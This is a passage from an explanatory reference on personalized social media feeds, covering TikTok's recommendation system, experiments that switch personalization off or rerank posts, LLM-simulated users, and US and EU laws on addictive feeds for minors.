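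ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, got a milder result with test accounts focused on cryptocurrency, Minecraft or male stand-up comedy. About half to three-fifths of their recommendations matched those topics, and few were extremist, although ISD's earlier tests with accounts imitating teenagers had turned up extremist videos. The 2020 browser data and the replica covered only adults, so the finding that subscriptions matter more than recommendations may not hold for teenagers watching Shorts on their phones.

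## TikTok's For You feed and what happens when personalization is off

TikTok's main feed, For You, is one of the purest interest-based feeds on any mass platform. About nine in ten videos people watch on TikTok come from accounts they don't follow, and the feed selects videos largely based on what they have watched. The heaviest users gain screen time and lose some sleep after they install the app, and about a quarter of the users in one survey showed signs of addiction. In three experiments, people who switched personalization off used the app less or reported less compulsive use, though in one they also enjoyed it less. These experiments replaced the personalized feed with a generic one, so they did not test friend-based feeds.

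### How For You chooses videos

TikTok starts playing a video as soon as the app opens, and swiping up brings the next one, whereas a YouTube viewer can go straight to a favourite channel.

TikTok describes its method only in broad terms, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) explains how a similar feed works on an unnamed Chinese short-video platform, one of the country's largest. In the usual stages, the software narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores them by predicted engagement and sends the top 10 to 20 to the user's phone. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. Because each video fills the screen and plays automatically, the user reacts to every one, even if only by swiping it away. Facebook can show several posts at once, so scrolling past them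 reveals much less about which ones interested the user.

Watching and skipping are implicit signals, which users send without meaning to. Likes, follows and taps on the "Not Interested" button are explicit signals. TikTok tells users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

The software also has to decide how often to show what a person already likes and how often to try something new. Suppose a woman watches cooking videos for 20 seconds on average, and there is a 10% chance that she would love chess videos and watch them for 40 seconds. Otherwise, she would swipe after 2 seconds. One chess video would hold her for an expected 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 seconds, 14.2 seconds less than a cooking video. But if she loves chess, she would watch each later chess video for 20 seconds longer than a cooking video. At a 10% chance, that is an expected gain of 2 seconds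 per later video, so the test increases her expected watch time if the feed would show her at least eight more chess videos after finding that she loves them.

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, estimated from users' viewing records that TikTok chose 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos a person saw based on known interests. That leaves at least half for other purposes, such as trying out new topics or testing new videos. According to Wei, TikTok shows each new video to a few hundred people before deciding whether to spread it further, so a video by someone with no followers can reach millions if the first viewers keep watching.

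In an interview with the University of Washington (2024), the researchers said that people are significantly more likely to see videos from accounts they follow, but these accounts supply little of the feed. The *Washington Post* collected six months of viewing records from more than 1,100 volunteers and found that followed accounts supplied only 10% of what they saw, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar share of 11–12% in a separate set of 107 donated histories, with a share below 15% for three-quarters of those users.

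The University of Washington interview also suggests why friends' videos do badly in such a feed. People were less likely to finish videos from accounts they followed, but more likely to engage with them in other ways. The researchers guess that people like a friend's video to show support, even when they don't much want to watch it. If so, ranking by watch time will push friends' videos down, while ranking by likes will push them up.

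### Which signals change the feed

On a feed of followed accounts, a person who is tired of a topic can unfollow whoever posts about it. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested what a TikTok user can do instead. They ran automated accounts on TikTok's phone app and could clone an account by replaying its viewing history to TikTok's servers under a new name. In a check, the clones' feeds were as personalized as the original's. The researchers could therefore give several accounts the same viewing history, make each one behave differently, and attribute any difference in their feeds to that behaviour.

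The researchers did five runs for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each run, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 videos. It then went through 200 videos on For You, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. For the next 200 videos, some clones of the account skipped everything, while others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested". For the last 200, half of these clones went back to watching videos on the topic and the other half kept rejecting them.

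| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed on the topic, account that watched it | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share of feed on the topic, account that skipped everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs with a relapse after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs with a relapse after "Not Interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The feed picked up each topic quickly, and both skipping videos and pressing "Not Interested" reduced it. In a separate test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that used "Not Interested". The 4.75% was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no interests on record. The button worked even though those accounts had first watched each video they rejected, so TikTok seems to give an explicit rejection more weight than watch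 time. The button reduced the topic more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 full runs. But people have to know it exists, because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

Kaplan and colleagues count a relapse when an account that goes back to watching a topic gets significantly more of it than a twin account that keeps rejecting it. Some relapse is desirable because tastes change, but it matters more for people who are trying to quit something. If a man who has given up gambling lingers over a few betting tips, his feed may fill up with them again. If he used a feed of followed accounts and had unfollowed the tipster, the tips could return only if he followed the account again or a friend reshared them.

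Real users may have less control than these bot accounts did. The bots rejected every video on a topic, while people are inconsistent and have many interests. That may be why Vombatkere and colleagues, who studied real users, found that scrolling past a video quickly made little difference. But rejection might have worked better if the bots had also replaced the old interest with a new one. TikTok may also have changed the system since the tests.

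### Time on TikTok and signs of compulsive use

Many of the *Post*'s volunteers used TikTok more over time. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that, among 800 American users, light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71 after five months, and from opening the app four times a day to eight. Heavy users stayed at around four hours and 20 openings a day. Light users' time could have risen partly by chance, if the *Post* grouped people by their first days on record and some happened to have a quiet week. But the same effect would have lowered heavy users' time, which didn't fall. Both groups also swiped slightly faster by the end.

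Because growing use is not necessarily compulsive, Yang and colleagues also surveyed 1,590 regular TikTok users in the US, the UK and Europe with a version of the Bergen scale. They classified 27% of all respondents, and 39% of those aged 18 to 24, as "highly likely addicted". People qualified if they scored at least 3 out of 5 on four of the six questions, or if they agreed that they were addicted to TikTok. The first rule alone would give about 23%. Since 3 is the middle score, these figures are better read as the share of people with several signs of compulsive use than as a diagnosis.

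The researchers then compared the answers with the 107 donated histories, which contain 4.2 million video views.

| | Highly likely addicted | Moderately likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily viewing | 1 hour 27 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average length of a session | 8.6 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Average gap between sessions | 4.0 hours | 4.7 hours | 9.1 hours |
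| Viewing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. | 44% | 50% | 51% |
| Videos from followed accounts | 12% | 12% | 11% |

People with the most signs of addiction opened the app more often and watched more in the evening and at night, but they did not stay longer each time. They were also younger and more often women, which may explain some of the difference. Viewing time alone was a poor guide to who was highly likely to be addicted, and a model that combined it with session size and similar features did only moderately well at identifying that group.

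The last row of the table is only weak evidence about friend-based feeds. People with more signs of addiction did not get more or fewer videos from accounts they followed. But almost everyone got very few, so the data can't show what would happen to someone whose feed was half videos from friends.

*Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* (Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan, 2026) examines whether TikTok adds to people's time on their phones or only replaces other apps. It uses detailed phone logs from nearly 7,000 Americans who installed TikTok, and compares changes in their screen time before and after installation using difference-in-differences, as in the study of early Facebook. Among heavy users, total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, or about half an hour a day, even though they cut back on other social media and games. Light users' total screen time did not change.

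Heavy TikTok users, roughly the top 10% of adopters, spent more than 30 minutes a day on the app, according to the Foster School of Business' *We've Long Suspected TikTok Was Stealing Our Sleep. Now There's Proof*. Their use peaked between 9 p.m. and 1 a.m. They went to bed about 12 minutes later each night and slept about 35 minutes less a week. The researchers inferred sleep from the longest stretch each day that the phone's screen was off. This measure can't distinguish sleep from lying awake with the phone off, but it changed as expected at weekends, on election night in 2020 and when the clocks changed. Heavy adopters of Netflix lost no measurable sleep.

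The study's weak point is that it defines heavy users by what they did after installing the app. Someone who has just lost a job or gone through a breakup may install TikTok, use it for hours and sleep badly, all because of that event. The result therefore shows that total screen time rose along with heavy TikTok use, probably partly because of it, but not how TikTok would affect a randomly chosen person.

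Heavy users also picked up their phones less often after installing TikTok. Uttara Ananthakrishnan thinks long sessions replaced the quick checks that notifications prompt on older social media. She blames the combination of short videos, autoplay, infinite scroll and personalization, and doubts that any one of them is solely responsible. The study can't separate their effects, since people who install TikTok get all of them at once.

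### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Luo and colleagues had something rarer, a randomized experiment run by a platform on its own feed. In spring 2022 the Chinese platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It then raised the clips' scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

Here f is the usual prediction, and b is a fixed bonus that applied only to these clips, between 1 and 5 a.m., until the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest.

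The campaign backfired. During the week it ran, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the clips gave the software new information about its users. It had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, and it rarely showed them any, so it had too little data to correct the estimate. When people watched a celebrity telling them to go to bed, the software counted this as interest in celebrities and changed what it showed them. Celebrity videos, games, anime and sport took up more of the feed, and news and books took up less.

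Random assignment makes the increase hard to dispute, but the explanation is less certain. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the clips caused the whole effect, it came from the extra 16.2%. Dividing the average increase in late-night use by that share (0.0574 ÷ 0.1622) gives 0.354 SD, so one clip of under 30 seconds would have nearly doubled late-night use among those who saw it because of the campaign. The changes in the feed look small by comparison. For example, games rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%, averaged over the whole treated group.

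TikTok's own reminders may have a similar problem. *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (University of Mississippi, 2025) describes research by Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan on TikTok's built-in break reminders and daily time limits, which led some users to spend more time on the app.

### Users who would pay for TikTok to disappear

People can also keep using an app because everyone around them does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments with real payments to measure how much US college students valued TikTok and Instagram. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, reports the results for TikTok.

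On average, users valued four weeks of TikTok access at $55, or $39 if fewer people on campus used the app. The researchers also asked how much users would need to be paid to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, including themselves. On average, users would instead have paid $24 for this to happen. The figure rose to $43 when the researchers included students who didn't use TikTok.

These answers fit together if being the only one without TikTok is worse than nobody having it. Let U stand for a student's wellbeing when she and everyone else use TikTok, N for her wellbeing when only she is off it, and Z for her wellbeing when nobody on campus has it. The answers imply:

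U − N = $55
Z − U = $24
Z − N = $79

By this estimate, a student who stays off TikTok is worse off by the equivalent of $79 over four weeks because other people use it. Users who stayed on an app they wished didn't exist most often said they feared missing out. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

Some students may have wanted TikTok gone because they thought it was bad for their classmates, which the calculation would wrongly count as a benefit to themselves. The students were also valuing the removal of TikTok from their campus only, not from the rest of the world. Still, the result makes it harder to treat time spent as proof that people are better off. It also complicates the contrast between the two kinds of feed, because TikTok shows mostly strangers' videos, yet students seem to stay on it partly because of people they know. The results for Instagram were similar,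 so the experiment gives no reason to think that either app is the worse trap.

### Three experiments without personalization

TikTok users in the European Union can turn personalization off because the law requires the option, and so can users of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese version. Researchers have used this option in three studies to test how much people's use of the apps depends on personalization. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) comes from the University of Amsterdam. The study by Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025) seems to be the experiment with about 700 TikTok users that *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports a study on Douyin.

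| | Participants | Comparison | Effect of switching personalization off |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For you vs. for everyone* | 88 TikTok users | A normal week, then a week with a less personalized feed | Shorter and less frequent use, more self-control, less enjoyment |
| Masciantonio and Gugushvili | 612 TikTok users in the EU | Two weeks without personalization, or normal use | Less problematic use; the feed seemed less responsive |
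| *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* | Douyin users in China | Four weeks without personalization, without Douyin, or normal use | Less use afterwards, higher reported efficiency at work or study, worse opinion of Douyin |

Problematic use is close to what this reference calls compulsive use, so the second study is the most direct test of compulsive use. It is also stronger than the Amsterdam study because it had a randomly assigned control group, while everyone in the Amsterdam study had the normal week first. Some Amsterdam participants may have used TikTok less in the second week simply because they were recording their use every day, or because the first week had been unusually heavy.

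The Amsterdam study is still valuable because it measured enjoyment and self-control together. When people switched off personalization, they gained control over their use but enjoyed TikTok less, so the time people spend on For You probably includes both compulsive use and use they enjoy. The results don't show how much of the time they no longer spent on TikTok was time they missed.

Masciantonio and Gugushvili also set out to measure mental health and political polarization, but report no comparable gain in either. The experiment could easily have missed a small gain, because with about 300 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.16 SD before statistical adjustment. That is more than twice the improvement in emotional state from leaving Facebook for six weeks in 2020. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, people who felt that TikTok adapted to them also reported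 better moods. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the loss of enjoyment in Amsterdam.

After the four weeks ended, Douyin users who had gone without personalization still used the app less. Those who had given up the app completely went back to their old habits and, surprisingly, reported worse mental health, perhaps because they missed it. The first group may have learned from a month with a duller Douyin that they didn't need it. Neither group changed in cognitive ability or in how polarized their opinions were.

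A less encouraging explanation is that the feed may have been worse when participants returned to it. They had turned personalization off by logging out of their accounts, according to the trial's registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022). When they logged back in a month later, Douyin may have had less data about them to base its recommendations on. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues) describes plans for a second run in the winter of 2024–25, which would ask participants whether the recommendations had got worse.

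Logging out removes more than personalization, because a guest also can't see a feed of the accounts they follow or reply to friends. The Douyin experiment therefore took away both interest-based recommendations and social connections, so it can't show which of them kept people on the app. Its finding on polarization is also limited. The plan for the second run measures polarization with four questions, such as whether success comes from hard work or luck, and none of them is about feelings towards political opponents.

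In all three experiments, people used the app less, or less compulsively, when the feed was less personalized. But the replacement was a generic feed, which few people would choose. A friend-based feed might have the same effect, or it might keep people on the app for a different reason. The students in the US experiment stayed on TikTok for fear of missing out, and a feed of their friends' posts would give them more to miss. To test this, researchers would need a third group that used only TikTok's feed of followed accounts.

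### Political and hateful videos

The three experiments focused on how people felt and behaved, so they offer little evidence about the videos they saw. Researchers do have some data on political videos. The *Post*'s records showed that before the 2024 US election, women got more videos about Kamala Harris and men got more about Donald Trump, according to NYU Tandon's *What's in your TikTok feed?*. Separate data from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project at New York University, showed that men were 12.5% more likely than women to see Trump videos. That gap is modest because if women had, for example, a 40% chance of seeing one in a given period, men would have had a 45% chance.

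Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project, says it is an open question how much of the difference comes from the software and how much from what people want. Researchers can't tell from viewing records, because men may have lingered on Trump videos and so led the feed to show them more. The cloning method could help if researchers gave two accounts the same viewing history, registered one as a man and the other as a woman, and compared their feeds.

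False information can spread differently on TikTok than on Facebook or WhatsApp. A false claim on For You can reach strangers without anyone sharing it if it holds the attention of the first few hundred viewers, even if none of them believe it or trust its maker. But TikTok, unlike WhatsApp, can also stop a false video from spreading by removing it from the pool of videos it recommends. The experiments on personalization did not test which of these two differences matters more.

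The largest experiment on harmful content in this kind of feed took place in India, on a platform similar to TikTok. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied 8 million people and replaced the personalized ranking with randomly chosen posts for a random group of them. The study focused on posts attacking minority groups, which are common on Indian social media.

People with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts. Most of the drop came from people with a stronger interest in such posts, who used the platform less. Seeing fewer posts reduces exposure even if the share of toxic posts stays the same. For example, someone who goes from 100 posts a day to 75, with 10% of them toxic in both cases, sees a quarter fewer toxic posts.

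Kalra also found that these users engaged more with the toxic posts they still saw. Similarly, when researchers showed Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources in 2020, the users engaged with the remaining ones at a higher rate. In both cases, changing the feed reduced what people saw without reducing their interest in it. This supports the view of Budak and colleagues that demand matters more than algorithms for the most extreme content, though years of personalized recommendations may have helped to create that demand.

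A random feed is an even less realistic alternative than a feed of popular posts. A platform that showed random posts would lose much of its audience, and the people who left could look for the same posts on other apps, so their total exposure to hateful posts may have fallen by less than 27%.

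## Experiments that rank posts by goals other than engagement

A platform can change the goal of its ranking without changing whose posts it shows. Facebook did this on a small scale in 2020, when it cut the boost for reshared posts on civic matters. Researchers have since tested other goals on real feeds without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that rearrange posts before people see them. Ranking by some of these goals made Democrats and Republicans slightly less hostile to each other, whether the extension only reordered the usual posts or also added new ones. None of the goals clearly improved wellbeing, and people whose extension hid toxic posts became more anxious and depressed. None of the experiments tested a feed of only friends' posts.

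### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to alter X's For You feed for 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. Participants used X on a computer for ten days, and the extension changed their feeds for the last seven. *Science* published the final version of the paper in 2025.

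A language model checked every political post for eight features:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for undemocratic candidates
- support for partisan violence
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- biased judgment of political facts

The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. About one post in ten qualified.

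They then ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds.

| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
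| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but the estimates for warmth are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for pushing posts down runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects on anger and sadness were probably short-lived, because they did not show up in the survey after the experiment. The researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so they can't say how long that effect lasted.

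Pushing hostile posts down the feed was a cleaner test of the ranking goal than adding them, because it changed only the order of posts, while adding them also changed the pool. Both had effects of similar size, although pushing posts down removed almost all hostile posts from view and adding posts introduced only a few. Each added post may have had more influence because it took the reader's side, or the similarity may be chance.

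The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares, though the experiment was too small to detect modest changes. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more engagement than milder ones. Engagement ranking may therefore spread hostility mainly by favouring political posts in general.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

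*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same method for longer and on more platforms. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 US adults to keep their usual feeds or to have one of five algorithms alter their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds together between September 2024 and February 2025. Judges chose three of the algorithms from a competition, and the researchers added two that used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for the study.

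The table shows what each algorithm did and its effects in standard deviations (SD). The polarization index combines feeling thermometers with questions about having friends from each party. The experience index covers whether people had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. An asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5% level.

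| Algorithm | What it did | Polarization | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats, outrage and stereotyping | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones in which liberals or conservatives departed from their side's usual views | −0.020 | −0.064* |
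| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones a language model expected both parties' voters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The second algorithm scored each post or comment like this:

score = B − ½F − ½T

The score is B − 0.5F − 0.5T. B is the average of six constructive traits. F is the average for fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combined measure of blame, outrage and alienation. T is the average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Suppose a former classmate posts a moving but furious story about a school closure, with B at 0.50, F at 0.40 and T at 0.20. It scores 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20. A neighbour's polite question about the closure, with B at 0.35 and F and T both at 0.05, scores 0.30 and ranks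 higher. Under Uprank Bridging, which uses B alone, the furious story would rank higher.

Across all five algorithms, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. That result is significant only at the 10% level, although the fall in the full index is significant at the 5% level. People seemed to warm to the other party and cool towards their own by similar amounts.

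The researchers had planned ten main outcomes. If they had divided the 5% threshold by ten to account for this, the decline in people's experience of the platforms would still have been statistically significant, but the fall in polarization would not. The evidence that people had worse experiences is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became less polarized.

Wellbeing did not change (−0.003 SD, margin of error about ±0.04). Empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about the other side's support for violence did not change either. Knowledge of the news also stayed the same, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. The researchers reported a small rise in trust in other people.

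They also report that people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These changes are roughly 7% to 11%, because participants averaged only a few minutes a day on each site on their computers. The figures are supposed to cover all five algorithms, but they probably describe only the two Jigsaw algorithms, which only reordered posts. They are almost identical to the figures for those two alone, whereas the five separate estimates for X average only about +0.13 minutes, and Diverse Approval cut time there by half a minute. Either way, a platform can rank posts by a different goal without losing much of its users' time. The researchers did not measure compulsive use.

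### Changing the order or the pool

The five algorithms allow a rough comparison between reordering posts and changing the pool they are drawn from. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" algorithm only reordered posts the platform had already selected, while "Add News" brought in posts from outlets that many users didn't follow. Both algorithms reduced polarization by almost the same amount, so ranking by a different goal can reduce polarization whether or not the pool changes.

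The pool of posts a feed draws from may matter more for how people experience the feed. Neither of the algorithms that only reordered posts made people's experiences significantly worse, while two of the three that brought in outside posts did. The third, Diverse Approval, did not clearly make them worse. Stray and colleagues suggest that the other two may have removed posts people valued. That can't be the whole explanation, because Add News removed nothing, though it did push other posts further down. Negative news may also have upset people.

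With about 1,400 people on each algorithm, most differences between the algorithms could be due to chance. All the feeds also started from posts the platforms had selected, so the experiment can't show whether starting from friends' posts would have changed the results.

### Hiding toxic posts altogether

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Warwick, tested an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit without reranking anything. The extension hid a post or comment if a classifier predicted that at least a third of human raters would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Over six weeks, the toxic share of what people saw fell from 7.75% to 0.05%.

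The 664 participants in the analysis answered standard screening questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Symptoms rose by 0.15 SD among people who had toxic posts removed from their feeds, compared with the control group. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points, and symptoms were still higher after twelve weeks. Some people in the control group had a similar number of randomly chosen posts removed, and their symptoms did not change, so the gaps in the feed did not cause the increase.

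The researchers think that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives. Someone who no longer sees her brother's furious argument with a neighbour also misses seeing what he cares about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, although this estimate rests on fewer answers because the researchers added the question partway through. The harm was larger for people who got more of their feed from ordinary people than from public figures and pages. It was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics rather than friends.

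This is the most direct evidence that the effect of a ranking goal depends on the pool of posts being ranked. A filter with few drawbacks in a feed of strangers may have more in a feed of friends. The researchers suggest moderating posts from peers more lightly than posts from influencers and institutions. That may work for rude posts, but it would be risky for false information, because ordinary Facebook users started most of the large chains of false posts in 2020.

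The result needs replication. The harm is more than twice as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook for six weeks in 2020, which is surprising for a filter that affected one post in thirteen. Estimates this large from small samples often shrink in later studies, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. The analysis included fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though dropout was unrelated to group assignment. Stray and colleagues found no change in wellbeing with a much larger sample, but they asked about good spirits and energy rather than symptoms, and their algorithms moved toxic posts down instead of deleting them.

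### Echo chambers among simulated users

Changing the ranking goal would achieve little if people's choices of whom to follow were enough to divide them. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) explored this possibility in *Can We Fix Social Media?* with 500 simulated users, each a language model with a profile based on a respondent to a US election survey. Users could write posts about news items, repost what they saw and follow one another.

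The researchers measured segregation with the E–I index:

E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

On average, about 92% of follow links joined people of the same party. The average score was −0.84 on the index (E − I)/(E + I), where E is the number of follow links between people of different parties and I is the number within the same party. A tenth of users held 75–80% of all followers.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But their basic platform did use a simple one, which filled half of each ten-post timeline with widely reposted posts by strangers. A version that showed strangers' posts newest first provides better evidence. In that version, the most popular user's following fell from about 203 to 56, but segregation did not fall, and strongly partisan users gained a larger advantage in followers. Ranking posts higher if they showed empathy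 and reasoning helped a little, cutting the share of same-party links to about 87%.

Their explanation is that people repost what provokes them, and others discover and follow the accounts that wrote those posts. This resembles what happened on X, where people who switched to For You began following more conservative activists. But the simulated users wrote only about news, whereas real networks also include colleagues, cousins and football clubs. That may be why the median Facebook user in 2020 got only about half of their feed from like-minded sources.

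Language models are also doubtful substitutes for people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that simulated users may exaggerate biases in the models' training data and differ too little from one another. If every simulated Republican behaves like a typical Republican, the network will look more divided than a real one. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) tests how well models imitate X users in English and German, and argues that researchers should check simulations against real behaviour in the same setting.

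Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, checked a simulation against an experiment with real people. When they added news to the feeds of 13,835 simulated users, engagement with news rose, as it had in the human experiment. But when they put two news posts near the top of a 40-post feed, news went from 1.1% to 40.8% of everything the simulated users liked, shared, commented on or followed. Real people would be unlikely to react so strongly, and the researchers had no human experiment to test that result against. Simulations like these are useful for choosing what to test on people, but they are weak evidence that echo chambers are unavoidable.

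### Small effects on a whole population

Stray and colleagues argue that their effect matters even though it is small. The gap between Americans' feelings towards the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a 1.5-degree reduction would reverse two and a half years of growth. On the polarization index, which has risen by 0.021 SD a year over the long run, a fall of 0.027 SD reverses only about 15 months. Other attempts to reduce hostility between the parties have moved the thermometer by an average of 5.4 degrees, but most were one-off sessions that would be hard to repeat for millions of people. A platform could change its ranking for everyone and keep the change in place.

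The full effect might also be larger than the experiment measured. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. As in the 2020 experiments, the change did not affect participants' friends or the people who write political posts. If every user's feed rewarded constructive posts, politicians and journalists might write differently. But nobody has tested this, and people who want attention could also learn to write posts that only look constructive to a classifier.

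A small drop in average hostility can matter at the extremes. If hostility follows a bell-shaped distribution, 2.28% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone's hostility fell by 0.027 SD, the share above that level would drop to about 2.13%, or roughly 280,000 fewer people in a country with 200 million adults. This assumes that the most hostile people change as much as everyone else, which the experiment did not show. The experiment also found no fall in support for partisan violence, and researchers disagree about whether dislike of the other party leads to such support.

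It is also unclear whether this result conflicts with the null results from 2020. Leaving Facebook for six weeks reduced affective polarization slightly more than the new algorithms did, so the conclusions differ partly because the Facebook study used a stricter threshold for significance.

The harms would also spread to all users. The same algorithms that reduced polarization by 0.027 SD made people's experiences worse by 0.038 SD. If hiding toxic posts raises the share of people with moderate anxiety or depression by 12 percentage points, hiding them for 10 million similar users would add about 1.2 million people to that group.

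## Laws and rulings on personalized feeds

New York and California have restricted personalized feeds for minors. Without a parent's consent, minors' main alternative will be posts from accounts they follow. The European Union requires the largest platforms to offer everyone a feed that doesn't use profiling, and to limit the harm their recommendations might do. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, accused TikTok of neglecting its duty to limit that harm. Experiments on adults suggest that less personalization can reduce compulsive use, but there is little evidence on minors, and no experiment has shown that a feed of followed accounts is safer overall.

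### Where the laws draw the line

California's SB 976 and New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, both from 2024, define an "addictive feed" in nearly the same way. California's definition covers any service that recommends, selects or prioritizes users' posts based even partly on information associated with the viewer or the viewer's device, according to federal judge Edward Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

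Under the exceptions, a platform can still show minors search results, private messages and posts by creators whose work they have "expressly and unambiguously" requested. Following an account counts as such a request, provided the platform doesn't use other personal information to rank the posts.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes a similar distinction for adults as well, but it only requires that users have a choice. Under Article 38, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

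| Feed | Allowed for minors in New York and California without parental consent? | Satisfies Article 38? |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Yes | Yes |
| Followed accounts, ranked by the user's past likes | No | No |
| The same popular posts for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Videos chosen from the user's watch history | No | No |

None of these laws distinguishes friends from strangers. Under the American laws, a feed counts as addictive if it puts a sister's photo first because the user often comments on her posts, but not if it shows strangers' most popular videos. Sorting posts newest first does not guarantee more posts from friends, as the 2020 experiment on Facebook showed.

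The American definitions also do not cover infinite scroll. In September 2026 California passed further laws that bar companies from offering teenagers personalized accounts with addictive features, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

### Age checks and parental consent

New York's attorney general released the final SAFE for Kids Act rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). Platforms need verifiable parental consent to give under-18s an addictive feed or to send them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. Platforms face penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, according to Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for Kids Act*.

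To enforce the age limit, platforms must check adults' ages too. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that platforms must use third-party systems, which may accept government ID but need not require it. Other methods include face scans and email checks. One verification company looks up where people have used their email address before, such as with a mortgage lender.

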